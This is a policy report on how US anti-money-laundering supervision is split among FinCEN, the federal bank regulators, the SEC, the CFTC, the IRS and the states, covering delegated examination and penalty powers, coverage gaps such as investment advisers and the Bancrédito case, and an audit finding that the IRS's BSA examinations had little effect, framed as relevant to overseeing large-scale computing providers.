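# Divided anti-money-laundering supervision in the United States and what it implies for overseeing computing power

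## What anti-money-laundering supervision is and who does it

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Someone with a large sum of drug money first gets the cash into the financial system, then moves it between accounts and companies to make its origin hard to trace, and finally brings it back through further transactions until the "dirty money" appears "clean", in the words of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 (BSA), which limits bank secrecy by requiring American financial firms to keep records and file reports that help the authorities find such money.

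Anti-money-laundering (AML) supervision means checking that firms meet these obligations. FinCEN does little of this itself. Eight other federal agencies examine firms on its behalf, and the states examine many of the same firms under their own laws. The BSA therefore offers more than fifty years of experience with a law that covers many kinds of firm and has several supervisors. Anyone designing oversight of the companies that rent out large-scale computing power must also choose between one supervisor and several.

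### What the BSA requires of firms

According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), a chapter of the federal tax agency's staff manual, Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) in October 1970 in response to reports of people bringing bags of unexplained cash to banks. Opponents challenged the law as an invasion of privacy, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974.

The oldest of the main duties is to report large cash transactions. When a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the firm files a currency transaction report with FinCEN. Smaller transactions count as one if they total more than $10,000 and are made by or for the same person. Before completing the transaction, the firm must verify the name and address of the person at the counter and record whom that person is acting for. The amount alone triggers the report, so a restaurant's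 deposit of its weekend takings can require one even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. Businesses outside finance, such as car dealers, report large cash payments on a separate form.

A firm files a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it judges that a transaction may involve crime, and it must not tell the customer. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank and credit union regulators restated the limits of that secrecy. A bank may not reveal that a SAR exists, but it may discuss the underlying transactions with the customer and ask where the money came from, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

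Firms must also build the internal controls that produce these reports. An AML program has four parts, called pillars: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures firms must also verify the identity of customers who open accounts. These firms have a fifth pillar, customer due diligence, which means understanding who the customer is and what activity to expect from the account. Other firms have fewer duties, as FinCEN (2026) explains in a proposed rule on AML programs. Insurers and dealers in precious metals, for example, need an AML program but have no general duty to identify customers like the one banks have. FinCEN roughly estimates in the same document that the average bank or credit union spends about $598,700 a year on its program.

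Several of these details may soon change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that the department was working on higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). On November 17, the FDIC (2026), one of the bank regulators, announced that FinCEN had proposed new customer due diligence rules. FinCEN can also tighten the requirements in particular areas. Under an order that runs to March 2027, some money services businesses near the southwest border must also report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000.

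### Examining a firm and investigating a crime

Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash into the same bank account on each of four days. None of the deposits requires a currency transaction report, but the pattern suggests structuring, the splitting up of cash transactions to avoid the report. Congress made structuring illegal in 1986.

An investigator wants to know who the customer is, where the cash came from and whether a prosecutor can prove an offence. A supervisor's examiner, who arrives months later, checks whether the bank's monitoring system flagged the deposits, whether a trained person looked at the alert, and whether the bank filed a SAR or recorded a sensible reason for not filing. The examiner may never learn whether the customer was a criminal. Because the examination tests the bank's controls, a bank can fail without ever having been used by a launderer, or meet every requirement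 and still be used by one.

The two jobs also differ in timing and outcome. An investigation begins with a suspicion, whereas federal examiners visit banks every 12 to 18 months whether or not they suspect anything. They review BSA compliance alongside the bank's general financial health, or "safety and soundness". If they find faults, the agency usually starts by telling the bank to correct them. For serious or persistent failures, it can take an enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a money penalty. The Department of Justice handles criminal cases and can also prosecute a bank whose own failures amount to a crime, so the same failures may lead to both supervisory action and prosecution.

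IRS examiners check firms' BSA compliance, while a separate IRS division, Criminal Investigation, pursues offenders. In *United States v. Deak-Perera* (1983), a federal court held that examiners may not use a BSA examination as cover for a tax examination.

### The supervisors

Most regulated firms already answer to a federal agency for reasons unrelated to money laundering, such as a bank's solvency or a broker's treatment of investors. American law calls such an agency a federal functional regulator. The functional regulator usually also examines the firm for BSA compliance, and the IRS examines firms that don't have one. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes this arrangement in detail. The arrangement's main features are still in place.

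**FinCEN** writes the BSA regulations and can penalize firms that break them. As the country's financial intelligence unit, it also receives and analyzes the reports and passes intelligence to investigators and to its counterparts abroad. It has assigned the routine examination of firms to other agencies.

The **Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC)**, part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold a federal charter. Since 2011 it has also supervised federal savings associations, after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which appears in older accounts of the system.

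**The Federal Reserve**, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. It often alternates examinations with the state that chartered the bank, or conducts them jointly.

The **Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)** insures bank deposits and supervises insured state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. It shares examinations with the states in the same way. A bank can therefore partly choose its federal supervisor by choosing its charter.

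**The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA)** does the same work for credit unions, which are deposit-taking cooperatives owned by their members. It examines federally chartered credit unions. State supervisors examine state-chartered ones, and NCUA examiners may join them when the risk warrants it.

The **Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)** supervises securities brokers, securities dealers and mutual funds. Self-regulatory organizations, chiefly the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), conduct most examinations of brokers. These organizations are industry bodies with legal power over their members. The SEC oversees them and also conducts its own examinations.

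**The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)** covers firms that handle customers' futures trades. When GAO described the system, the CFTC relied on self-regulatory organizations for every BSA examination. The main one is the National Futures Association.

**The Internal Revenue Service (IRS)** examines the businesses that the other supervisors do not. These include casinos, insurers, jewelry wholesalers, mortgage companies and a few hundred banks without a federal regulator. The IRS also examines money services businesses (MSBs), the non-bank firms that transmit money, exchange currency or cash checks. FinCEN guidance issued in 2013 classified many crypto exchanges as MSBs.

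**The states** charter banks and license many MSBs, and they can examine both under their own laws. In 2004, about a third of state banking departments reported that they did not examine for BSA compliance, though GAO found them more active by 2009.

A smaller agency, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), examines the Federal Home Loan Banks and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The table combines FinCEN's 2026 list of examining agencies with its estimates of the number of firms.

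| Federal examining agency | Firms it covers | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Banks, divided by charter and Federal Reserve membership | 4,336 |
| NCUA | Credit unions | 4,287 |
| SEC | Securities brokers and dealers; mutual funds | 4,633 |
| CFTC | Futures firms | 954 |
| FHFA | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, federal home loan banks | 13 |
| IRS | MSBs and their agents, casinos, insurers, precious-metals dealers, loan companies, credit card operators, banks without a federal regulator | 354,537 |
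| **All** | | **368,760** |

The IRS is thus responsible for 96 percent of the firms. Of these, 307,212 are agents of MSBs, often shops that sell money orders or transfers for a larger company. Without the agents, the IRS share is still 77 percent. The number of firms is a poor guide to the amount of money they move, since one large bank moves more than thousands of check cashers combined. Some of the counts are also approximate, because FinCEN used 2022 Census Bureau business statistics for jewelry wholesalers and loan companies.

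### Why several agencies share the work

The division developed piece by piece, mostly before there was a central body that could supervise. The 1970 act gave authority to the Treasury, but the government relied on examiners who were already visiting banks for other reasons to check compliance. In 1986 Congress made money laundering itself a federal crime and directed each banking regulator to require banks to set up BSA compliance procedures, which gave those regulators their own duty under banking law. Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady set up FinCEN in 1990, according to its later director James Freis. Supervision was not its original purpose. According to FinCEN's own timeline, it was created because financial investigations lacked intelligence analysis. A 1992 law authorized the Treasury to require SARs and AML programs, and in 1994 the Treasury Secretary made FinCEN's director responsible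 for BSA compliance. By then the banking agencies had been examining banks for years. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, made FinCEN a full bureau and required AML programs across the financial industry, including at mutual funds, brokers, insurers and MSBs. Firms that had a functional regulator were assigned to it, and the IRS became responsible for the rest.

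FinCEN has stayed small throughout. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* puts its staff at the equivalent of 273 full-time employees for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, almost the same as five years earlier, and its appropriation at $185.2 million. The administration has asked for a staff of 314 the following year. At the 2026 level, there are about 1,350 regulated firms for every FinCEN employee, and many of those employees analyze intelligence or run computer systems.

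The examining agencies are much larger than FinCEN. FinCEN estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 federal examiners review firms for BSA compliance. The OCC alone spent $1.2 billion on supervision in fiscal 2025, more than six times FinCEN's entire appropriation. These figures overstate the effort spent on laundering controls, because bank examiners spend much of their time on loans, capital and management. But they show what it would take for FinCEN to replace the current examiners with its own.

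### One pool of reports, many examiners

Reporting is much simpler than examination. All firms that file SARs or currency transaction reports send them electronically to FinCEN, which received nearly 29 million BSA filings in fiscal 2025. FinCEN keeps the filings in a single database and gives other agencies access by written agreement. In fiscal 2024, 432 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies had access.

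A fraudster might move stolen money from a national bank to a brokerage account and then abroad through a money transmitter. If all three firms notice, each files a suspicious activity report to the same database, where an investigator can find all three reports by searching for the fraudster's name. But the OCC examines the bank's controls, FINRA the broker's and the IRS the transmitter's. Each works on its own schedule and writes up its own findings, and FinCEN learns of significant violations through information-sharing agreements with the agencies.

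The United States has centralized the collection of reports but divided the work of examining the firms that file them. Criticisms of the divided examination do not necessarily apply to the central collection, but weak examination can still leave the database incomplete, because it contains only what firms send. If a money transmitter ignores its duties and no examiner ever visits, its customers' transactions never reach the database. An investigator who searches for one of those customers cannot tell whether the customer did nothing suspicious or the firm failed to report.

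## How FinCEN delegates examinations but keeps penalties

One federal regulation, 31 CFR 1010.810, assigns the examination of firms to other agencies and leaves FinCEN the power to fine firms under the BSA. Bank regulators and states also have powers under banking and licensing law that do not depend on FinCEN.

If FinCEN withdrew every delegation of examination authority, the IRS could no longer examine a money transmitter's AML program, because its authority comes from FinCEN's regulation. The OCC would still have to review the AML program of every national bank it examined, because a banking statute requires it. States could still inspect the transmitters they license. FinCEN's power to fine any of these firms would not change.

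### The regulation, paragraph by paragraph

Congress gave the BSA's powers to the Secretary of the Treasury. Section 5318 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* allows the Secretary to delegate them to "an appropriate supervising agency". The Secretary delegated authority to administer the act to FinCEN's director, and FinCEN delegated examinations to other agencies. That delegation is in section 1010.810, whose current text appears in *Part 1010—General Provisions* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

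Paragraph (a) gives FinCEN's director overall authority for enforcement and compliance, including "coordination and direction of procedures and activities ...". That power is strong on paper, but it covers only what the other agencies do as delegates, not what they do under their own statutes.

Paragraph (b) delegates examination authority in ten assignments. The OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the NCUA each cover the institutions they already examine regularly for safety and soundness. The SEC, the CFTC and the FHFA cover the firms in their own fields. Customs and Border Protection covers only the reports that people must file when they carry or ship more than $10,000 in cash across the border. One assignment still gives savings institutions to the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989. The error does little harm, because the bank assignments go to whichever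 agency regularly examines the institution, and for federal savings associations that is now the OCC.

The remaining assignment, (b)(8), makes the IRS the examiner for all financial institutions that no federal bank supervisor examines for safety and soundness, except the securities and futures firms that the SEC and CFTC cover. Once Treasury treats a new kind of business as a financial institution under the BSA, the IRS becomes its examiner by default unless someone amends the list. Nobody had to decide that the IRS was the right examiner for casinos, jewelry wholesalers or crypto exchanges. The clause therefore leaves few gaps in legal coverage, but it does not ensure that the IRS has the staff or expertise to examine each new industry.

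Paragraph (c) assigns criminal investigation to Customs for the cross-border cash reports and to the IRS for everything else. Paragraph (d) leaves civil penalties with FinCEN's director.

Paragraph (e) requires the examining agencies to send the director periodic reports, in the form and at the intervals the director chooses. The agencies may also submit evidence of specific violations at any time, but the regulation does not require them to, which is one reason FinCEN also needs information-sharing agreements with them.

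Paragraph (f) allows the director, as well as the delegates, to examine a firm's books and records, so FinCEN still has its own power to examine. It could send its own staff into a bank or a casino, though it has too few to do so often.

### How the fines stayed with FinCEN

The eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* lists the maximum penalties under paragraph (d) as $1,430 for a single negligent violation and $111,308 for a pattern of negligence. For a willful violation, the maximum is the greater of $71,545 or the transaction amount, which is capped at $286,184. If a firm willfully fails to maintain the compliance procedures that Treasury requires, each day at each office counts as a separate violation. A firm with one office and no procedures for a year could therefore face a penalty of up to about $26 million.

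In 1994 Congress required the Treasury Secretary to delegate to the federal banking agencies the authority to impose BSA penalties on banks and other depository institutions. Under the provision, reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 USC 5321*, the Secretary "shall delegate" this authority but may set terms by regulation, including a cap on the fines. According to GAO's *BSA Civil Penalty Case Processing* (1998), the purpose was efficiency, since bank regulators would be able to fine institutions directly instead of referring violations to FinCEN.

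Referred penalty cases took an average of 3.02 years to process between 1992 and 1997, according to GAO's summary of its findings, *Money Laundering*. The average for cases closed in 1997 was 4.23 years, and the longest case took more than ten. The government has only six years from a transaction to impose a penalty, so it risked losing cases altogether because of these delays. FinCEN had not yet proposed a rule to carry out the delegation, and its strategic plan indicated that this might not happen before 2002.

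Treasury had still not delegated penalty authority to the bank regulators by 2004, when GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2004) recorded FinCEN's objection that they might be less inclined to impose BSA penalties. The objection has some merit, since a regulator that has examined a bank for years may prefer a quiet correction to a public fine, particularly if the fine would draw attention to what its own examiners missed. But FinCEN was also defending its own authority, and a penalty that arrives four years late is a weak deterrent too. Treasury seems never to have made the delegation. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Civil penalties* lists no change to the 1994 mandate since its enactment, and paragraph (d) still places the penalties with FinCEN's director.

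This matters less for banks because their regulators can fine them under banking law anyway. The mandate would have changed nothing for money transmitters and casinos, since it covers only depository institutions.

FinCEN has delegated the power to impose penalties in one area. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them each year in a foreign bank account report, or FBAR. Under an agreement of April 2003, now reflected in paragraph (g), the IRS has almost all of the authority to enforce this duty. It can investigate, summon records, issue rulings on what the rules mean, and impose and collect fines. The arrangement is natural because the reports come mostly from people the IRS already deals with as taxpayers. Paragraph (g) still refers to a separate penalty rule, section 1010.820. Treasury has since removed that rule in a clean-up of unnecessary regulations, as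 Compliance Alliance reported, but the penalties remain because they are in the statute.

The IRS received less authority in (b)(8) than under the FBAR arrangement. As an examiner of financial firms, it can inspect records and, under a separate rule, summon documents and witnesses for civil enforcement. It cannot impose civil penalties on a firm or make the final decision on what a rule means. IRS's *Introduction and Program Structure* (2025), another chapter of the agency's staff manual, states that FinCEN holds both powers.

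The IRS has a mixed role in the cash reports that car dealers and other non-financial businesses file. A 2015 memorandum gave it authority to examine these businesses under the BSA, but the tax code requires the same report, and the IRS acts on its own authority when it applies the tax code.

### What bank regulators can do without FinCEN

Section 1818(s) of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* contains the BSA duties that Congress gave the banking agencies in 1986. Each agency must issue regulations that require its banks to establish and maintain procedures "reasonably designed to assure and monitor" compliance with the BSA. A bank's AML program therefore has to satisfy both FinCEN's rules and its own regulator's. Whenever an agency examines an insured bank, it must review these procedures and describe any problem with them in the examination report.

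The section then removes some of the regulator's discretion. The agency "shall" issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank has failed to establish and maintain the procedures, or has failed to correct a problem that the agency previously reported to it. In 2020 the agencies published a joint statement on how they apply this. As the ABA Banking Journal (2020) summarized it, agencies issue an order in those two situations but may choose formal or informal action for other faults, such as deficiencies in filing SARs. A bank with a sound program that files some SARs late might therefore get a private request to improve, but its regulator must issue an order if the bank fails to correct a program fault that examiners have already reported.

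A cease-and-desist order can forbid conduct and also require the bank to act, for example by hiring a compliance officer or reviewing old transactions. The agency starts by serving a notice of charges that sets out the facts and a hearing date, normally 30 to 60 days later. A bank that does not appear at the hearing is treated as having consented to the order. A consent order takes effect on the date it specifies, and a contested order takes effect 30 days after service. The agency must normally publish the final order. It can also impose money penalties under the same section, which go to the Treasury rather than the agency's own budget.

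As the insurer of deposits, the FDIC can also recommend in writing that the OCC or the Federal Reserve take enforcement action against a bank. If the agency neither acts nor offers an acceptable plan within 60 days, the FDIC's board can vote to have the FDIC act instead. The board must first find a ground, such as an unsafe practice or a risk to the deposit insurance fund, so a purely technical BSA violation might not be enough.

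All of these powers are in banking law. FinCEN did not delegate them and cannot withdraw them.

### Relying on the states

All ten assignments of BSA examinations in paragraph (b) of the eCFR text go to federal bodies, although people sometimes describe FinCEN as delegating examinations to the states. The paragraph also leaves out the industry organizations that examine most brokers and futures firms, because they work under the SEC and the CFTC.

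The states examine banks and money transmitters under their own laws. FinCEN can use those examinations because the *Money Remittances Improvement Act of 2014*, a two-page law, allows the Treasury Secretary to "rely on examinations conducted by a State supervisory agency" for a category of financial institution.

A delegate examines firms under federal authority, owes FinCEN periodic reports and is subject to the director's power to coordinate and direct. FinCEN has less control when it relies on a state examiner, who acts under state authority. It can accept or disregard the state's findings, but the 2014 act does not allow it to tell the state which firms to visit or what to check.

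The act's conditions are loose. The Secretary must determine either that the BSA applies to the category of firm or that the state agency examines that category for BSA compliance. Read literally, the act lets the Secretary rely on a state agency that never checks BSA compliance, provided the firms have BSA duties. That would be a strange use of the power, but the wording leaves the quality of state examinations entirely to Treasury's judgment. The only procedural requirement is that Treasury consult state agencies when it makes rules to carry out the act. Congress put a matching provision in banking law, now section 1958 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code.

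Sponsors wanted to reduce repeated examinations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Law Aims to Limit Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Burdens for Money Transmitters* (2014), the law could ease the burden on transmitters and the banks that serve them, which faced overlapping inquiries from federal and state examiners. But the act only gives permission to the Secretary, so a transmitter that has just passed a state examination has no right to use that result to turn away the IRS.

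An older provision of the BSA lets the Secretary exempt a class of transactions within a state if the state's own law imposes substantially similar requirements and adequately provides for their enforcement. State law would then replace the federal requirement, whereas reliance under the 2014 act leaves the firm's federal duties in place.

### One failure at five firms

Suppose examiners find the same fault at five firms. Each has a written AML policy but no compliance officer, no training and no independent testing. The table shows who can take what action.

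| Firm | Who examines | Who can order correction | Who can fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC; FDIC as backup | OCC under banking law; FinCEN under the BSA |
| State bank in the Federal Reserve System | Federal Reserve and the state | Federal Reserve; the state; FDIC as backup | Federal Reserve under banking law; FinCEN under the BSA; the state if its law allows |
| Insured state bank outside the System | FDIC and the state | FDIC; the state | FDIC under banking law; FinCEN under the BSA; the state if its law allows |
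| Money transmitter licensed in forty states | IRS under the BSA; the forty states under their licensing laws | Each state under its licensing law; a federal court at Treasury's request | FinCEN under the BSA; states whose laws allow it |
| Casino | IRS under the BSA; state or tribal regulators under gaming law | The gaming regulator under its own law; a federal court at Treasury's request | FinCEN under the BSA; the gaming regulator if its law allows |

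At the national bank, OCC examiners must describe the failure in their report, and the OCC must issue a cease-and-desist order. The OCC and FinCEN can also each fine the bank under separate legal powers. In 2004, FinCEN assessed a $25 million penalty against Riggs Bank for systemic BSA failures, and the OCC assessed another $25 million at the same time. A single payment of $25 million satisfied both penalties.

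The Federal Reserve has the same duty to issue an order against the state bank that belongs to its system, but it must first tell the state supervisor what it intends to do and why, and give the state a set period to obtain a satisfactory correction. If the state does so, the federal case may end there. The bank cannot challenge a federal order on the ground that the Federal Reserve skipped these steps.

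For an insured state bank outside the Federal Reserve System, the FDIC takes the Federal Reserve's place and must give the state the same notice. No other federal bank regulator has a comparable backup power over this bank, because the FDIC, which has that power over other banks, is already in charge. If the bank had no federal deposit insurance, it would have no federal bank examiner, and the IRS would examine it instead. If a court convicts an insured state bank of money laundering, whether or not the bank belongs to the system, the FDIC must open proceedings that could end its deposit insurance.

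The money transmitter has far more potential examiners but faces a weaker federal response. IRS examiners can record the failure, tell the firm about it and refer the case to FinCEN, but they cannot issue an order like the OCC's. FinCEN can impose a penalty, and Treasury can ask a federal court for an injunction, but neither has to act. Each of the forty states can use its license as leverage, and can suspend or revoke it where state law permits, but its order does not bind the other thirty-nine.

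The casino is in a similar position, except that a gaming regulator oversees it instead of the banking departments. The BSA covers casinos and card clubs with more than $1 million in annual gaming revenue, whether a state or a tribe licenses them. Gaming regulators inspect for their own reasons, such as checking that the games are fair, and any power they have to correct an AML failure depends on gaming law.

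A federal agency must therefore act on the failure at the three banks, but officials can choose whether to act on the same failure at the other two firms. A bank examiner's agency can compel correction by itself, while an IRS examiner who finds a serious failure depends on FinCEN to take up the case.

### Who directs the examiners

The Treasury remains legally responsible for all this. Section 1958 of the U.S. Code makes the Secretary responsible for assuring compliance with the recordkeeping part of the BSA, though it allows the Secretary to delegate the work, and section 1010.810 gives FinCEN's director overall authority for the whole system. FinCEN is the obvious agency for Congress to ask why a class of firms went unexamined, yet it neither employs nor pays most of the examiners.

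This separation applies even to the OCC, which is part of the Treasury. The Comptroller of the Currency appoints the examiners, with the Secretary's approval, and decides how often they visit each national bank, under the law reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*. Bank fees pay for the examiners and do not count as appropriated government money, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §481*. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the Secretary may not delay the Comptroller's rules or intervene in matters before the Comptroller, including enforcement actions, unless a law specifically provides for it. If the Secretary cannot tell the OCC to bring a case against a bank, FinCEN's director, who works for the Secretary, cannot either. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC are outside the Treasury.

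The director's power of "direction" under paragraph (a) does not fully solve this, because bank examiners act in two capacities on the same visit. They test a bank against FinCEN's regulations under delegated authority, which the director can in principle direct, but they review the bank's procedures under their own agency's authority in section 1818(s). An agency that disliked FinCEN's instructions could do much of the same work under its own statute. FinCEN's 2026 proposal that bank regulators consult it before taking certain AML actions is an attempt to gain influence over the work they do under their own authority.

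The legal position is simpler for the IRS, because nearly all of its BSA work on financial firms is delegated. But the IRS still employs the examiners, selects the cases and draws up the yearly work plan. According to the IRS manual, managers track that plan by measures such as the hours spent on each case and the number of cases opened and closed. Field examiners are not allowed to contact FinCEN directly and must send questions through their managers and a liaison. How well the IRS covers its firms therefore depends heavily on budget and staffing decisions that FinCEN does not make.

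FinCEN has some influence over its delegates. It writes the rules they examine against, and only it can interpret those rules authoritatively. Under the same part of the eCFR, oral opinions from IRS or bank agency staff do not bind it. FinCEN can demand periodic reports, examine a firm itself, or fine a firm whose regulator was lenient. It can also take back the delegated authority, but that threat is hard to make credible because FinCEN lacks the staff to take over the examinations.

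## Firms left without effective examination

A system with many supervisors may still leave some firms without one, or with one that makes little difference. A coverage gap exists in law when no rule requires a firm to guard against money laundering, or when no agency has the authority to check that it does. It exists in practice when the rule and the examiner are both in place, but the examiner rarely visits or can do little about the failures it finds.

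Neither kind of gap proves that dividing the work was a mistake. A single national supervisor could not have enforced a rule that Treasury had not written, and it would also have missed firms if Congress had funded too few examiners. The division is at fault only where a single agency would probably have done better.

### Banks without a federal regulator

For nearly two decades, Treasury exempted banks without a federal functional regulator from having to run an AML program, although they still had to file SARs. The exemption arose because FinCEN's rule let banks comply by following their functional regulator's own program rule, which left banks without such a regulator no rule to follow. FinCEN removed the exemption in September 2020 and gave the banks until March 15, 2021, to comply.

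One of these firms was Bancrédito International Bank and Trust Corporation of San Juan, Puerto Rico, an international banking entity. Banks of this type receive tax benefits and may not serve residents of the island. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), many of Bancrédito's customers were in Venezuela and regularly sent large sums abroad in dollars. The US government repeatedly named Venezuela as a high risk for money laundering.

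Puerto Rican law required the bank to comply with the BSA, and the island's Commissioner of Financial Institutions examined it in 2010, 2012 and 2014, finding BSA failures each time. In October 2015 the bank signed an order promising to correct them. It had filed no SARs until 2016. The commissioner found more failures in 2017 and 2019, and after the 2019 examination told the bank to file late reports on more than 300 transactions. The bank agreed to do so for 182 of them. In many of those reports it added text disputing that the activity was suspicious, which FinCEN considered misleading to investigators. An outside consultant later agreed with the commissioner about all the transactions.

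Some of the unreported transactions involved the bank's founder and chairman. In May 2017 he wired $1 million from his investment company to an associate's personal account at the bank, and the associate immediately sent it on to a corporate account elsewhere. Both men told the bank they were exchanging dollars for euros at a good rate, but the bank had no evidence that the associate held a euro account.

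The commissioner fined the bank in December 2021, began legal proceedings in May 2022 and appointed a receiver in January 2023. FinCEN imposed a $15 million penalty that September, in its first action against an international banking entity and its first use of the new program rule. The receiver, by then in charge of the bank, signed the order, according to American Banker's *Puerto Rico bank linked to bribery scandal*. Bloomberg Law's *Puerto Rico Bank Shareholder Sues Over US Money Laundering Deal* (2023) reported that the bank's shareholder sued the firm handling the liquidation over the deal. The federal penalty came thirteen years after the first bad examination, when the bank was no longer operating and could not be reformed.

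Divided supervision explains part of this. FinCEN's rule relied on the functional regulators, so it left out banks that had none. The IRS was formally the bank's federal BSA examiner, yet Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Leverages “Gap Rule” for Violations of the Bank Secrecy Act* describes the bank as regulated only by the Puerto Rican commissioner. However, Treasury could have ended the exemption at any time with one regulation, as it eventually did. The exemption also does not explain the missing SARs, since the duty to file them applied throughout and FinCEN could have penalized the bank years earlier for not filing.

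### Investment advisers and sweepstakes casinos

Investment advisers manage money for clients from retired couples to foreign governments. According to the U.S. Treasury's national money laundering risk assessment, the *2026 NMLRA*, more than 15,900 advisers registered with the SEC reported $148.5 trillion under management. Nearly 5,800 others advise private funds and file reports with the SEC without registering. Being an adviser does not by itself require any of these firms to run an AML program under the BSA.

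Treasury proposed to change this in 2003 and again in 2015, but did not finish either rule. Its February 2024 assessment found that corrupt foreign officials, tax evaders and others had used advisers to bring money into the United States. Treasury also warned that foreign states could use venture capital funds to access sensitive technology. That September, FinCEN issued a final rule under which advisers would have to run AML programs and file SARs from January 1, 2026, and the SEC would examine them.

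FinCEN postponed the rule before it took effect. It granted temporary relief in August 2025, proposed a delay in September and adopted the delay on December 31, the day before the duties were due to begin. The new date is January 1, 2028 (FinCEN, 2025).

FinCEN received 22 comments on the delay and responded to them in the Federal Register (2026). Supporters argued that an AML program takes years to plan and build, and that FinCEN needed time to clarify the rule. Opponents, including groups that campaign for financial transparency, said that advisers had known of the deadline since 2024 and that many already had some controls because they belonged to the same group as a bank or broker. They warned that criminals and sanctioned persons would exploit the gap. FinCEN conceded that the delay might prolong the financial system's exposure to known risks, but went ahead, citing the administration's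 deregulatory policy and its own plan to review whether the rule's benefits justified its costs. It estimated that advisers would save about $1.45 billion, but said the combined economic effect of the delay was difficult to quantify.

An SEC case from January 2025 shows how little an examiner can do without a rule to enforce. The SEC charged Navy Capital Green Management with misleading investors. The firm advised a private fund that had foreign investors with opaque ownership. It had told investors that it voluntarily followed customer due diligence laws, but it did not always carry out the checks it described. The SEC could bring this charge only because the firm had made those claims.

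Sanctions law does cover advisers. In December 2025 IPI Partners, a private equity firm that develops and operates data centers, agreed to pay more than $11 million over investments it held for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch under US sanctions. But sanctions apply only to people and companies the government has already identified, while an AML program should also catch suspicious customers who are not on any list.

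This gap exists because Treasury chose not to have a rule in force, not because supervision is divided. The SEC already examines registered advisers for other reasons, so the government has a trained examiner available. A single AML supervisor inside Treasury would have been bound by the same decision.

Sweepstakes casinos are different because their federal coverage depends partly on decisions by the states. These websites offer casino games for free but use two kinds of game credit, one of which players can exchange for money. U.S. Department of the Treasury officials explain that this structure keeps the sites outside many gambling laws and that the lack of oversight may attract launderers. The BSA's casino rules generally cover only licensed businesses, so a business that avoids state licensing can avoid the federal rules too, although FinCEN may still be able to treat some gaming sites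 as money transmitters. Sharing responsibility with the states therefore does contribute to this gap, but Congress or Treasury could close it with a definition that does not depend on a license.

### Examinations without penalties

The law covers most of the firms assigned to the IRS, and the problem is what happens after they are examined. The main evidence is a 2018 audit, *The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact*, by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS.

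The auditors took a random sample of 140 cases from the 24,212 BSA examinations that the IRS had closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. Examiners had found violations in 105 of the sampled cases, or 75 percent. In 100 of those, the firm had faults in the AML program itself. In all 105 cases, the IRS sent the firm a letter listing its violations and closed the file without referring the case to FinCEN for a penalty.

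The IRS had already examined 43 of the 105 firms since 2011, and 41 of those had violations both times. In 26 cases the firm repeated the same violation. The auditors thought these 26 looked willful and that the IRS should have referred them. Two examiners told the auditors that the reviews were a "waste of time" when they kept finding the same problems.

The table shows the program's size and what it sent onward. The staff figures include managers and support staff, who also worked on the cash reports that non-financial businesses file. The cost figure covers only labor for BSA examinations.

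| Fiscal year | Full-time staff | BSA examinations closed | Labor cost | Cases examiners proposed for FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 376 | 8,165 | $31.7 million | 42 |
| 2015 | 311 | 7,798 | $26.3 million | 34 |
| 2016 | 288 | 7,080 | $26.1 million | 40 |
| **Total** | | **23,043** | **$84.1 million** | **116** |

The IRS could not explain why its performance reports showed 1,169 fewer examinations than its database. Examiners proposed penalties in 116 cases, about one in two hundred on either count. IRS analysts forwarded 80 of these to FinCEN. By the end of 2017, FinCEN had issued 11 warning letters, closed 12 cases without action and left 49 undecided, partly because of delays at both agencies. The audit reports six penalties in one place and five, totaling $21 million, in another.

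Criminal referrals were no more successful. BSA examiners sent 40 cases to IRS Criminal Investigation, which accepted 15 and later dropped seven of those. Three had reached the Department of Justice by early 2018, and none had led to a prosecution. Of the 19 rejections the auditors reviewed, nine occurred because federal prosecutors wanted cases that would appeal to a jury and bring a significant sentence. A case against a check casher for having no training program is unlikely to meet those criteria.

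The auditors also compared the program's total labor cost of $96.9 million, including the work on cash reports, with $39.4 million in penalties. This is a poor measure of supervision, because the examinations might still have been worth the money if every firm had obeyed the law and paid no penalties. The audit also did not test whether firms improved after a visit or did better than firms the IRS had never visited, so its method could not fully support its title. The repeated violations are better evidence, though they come from only 43 firms.

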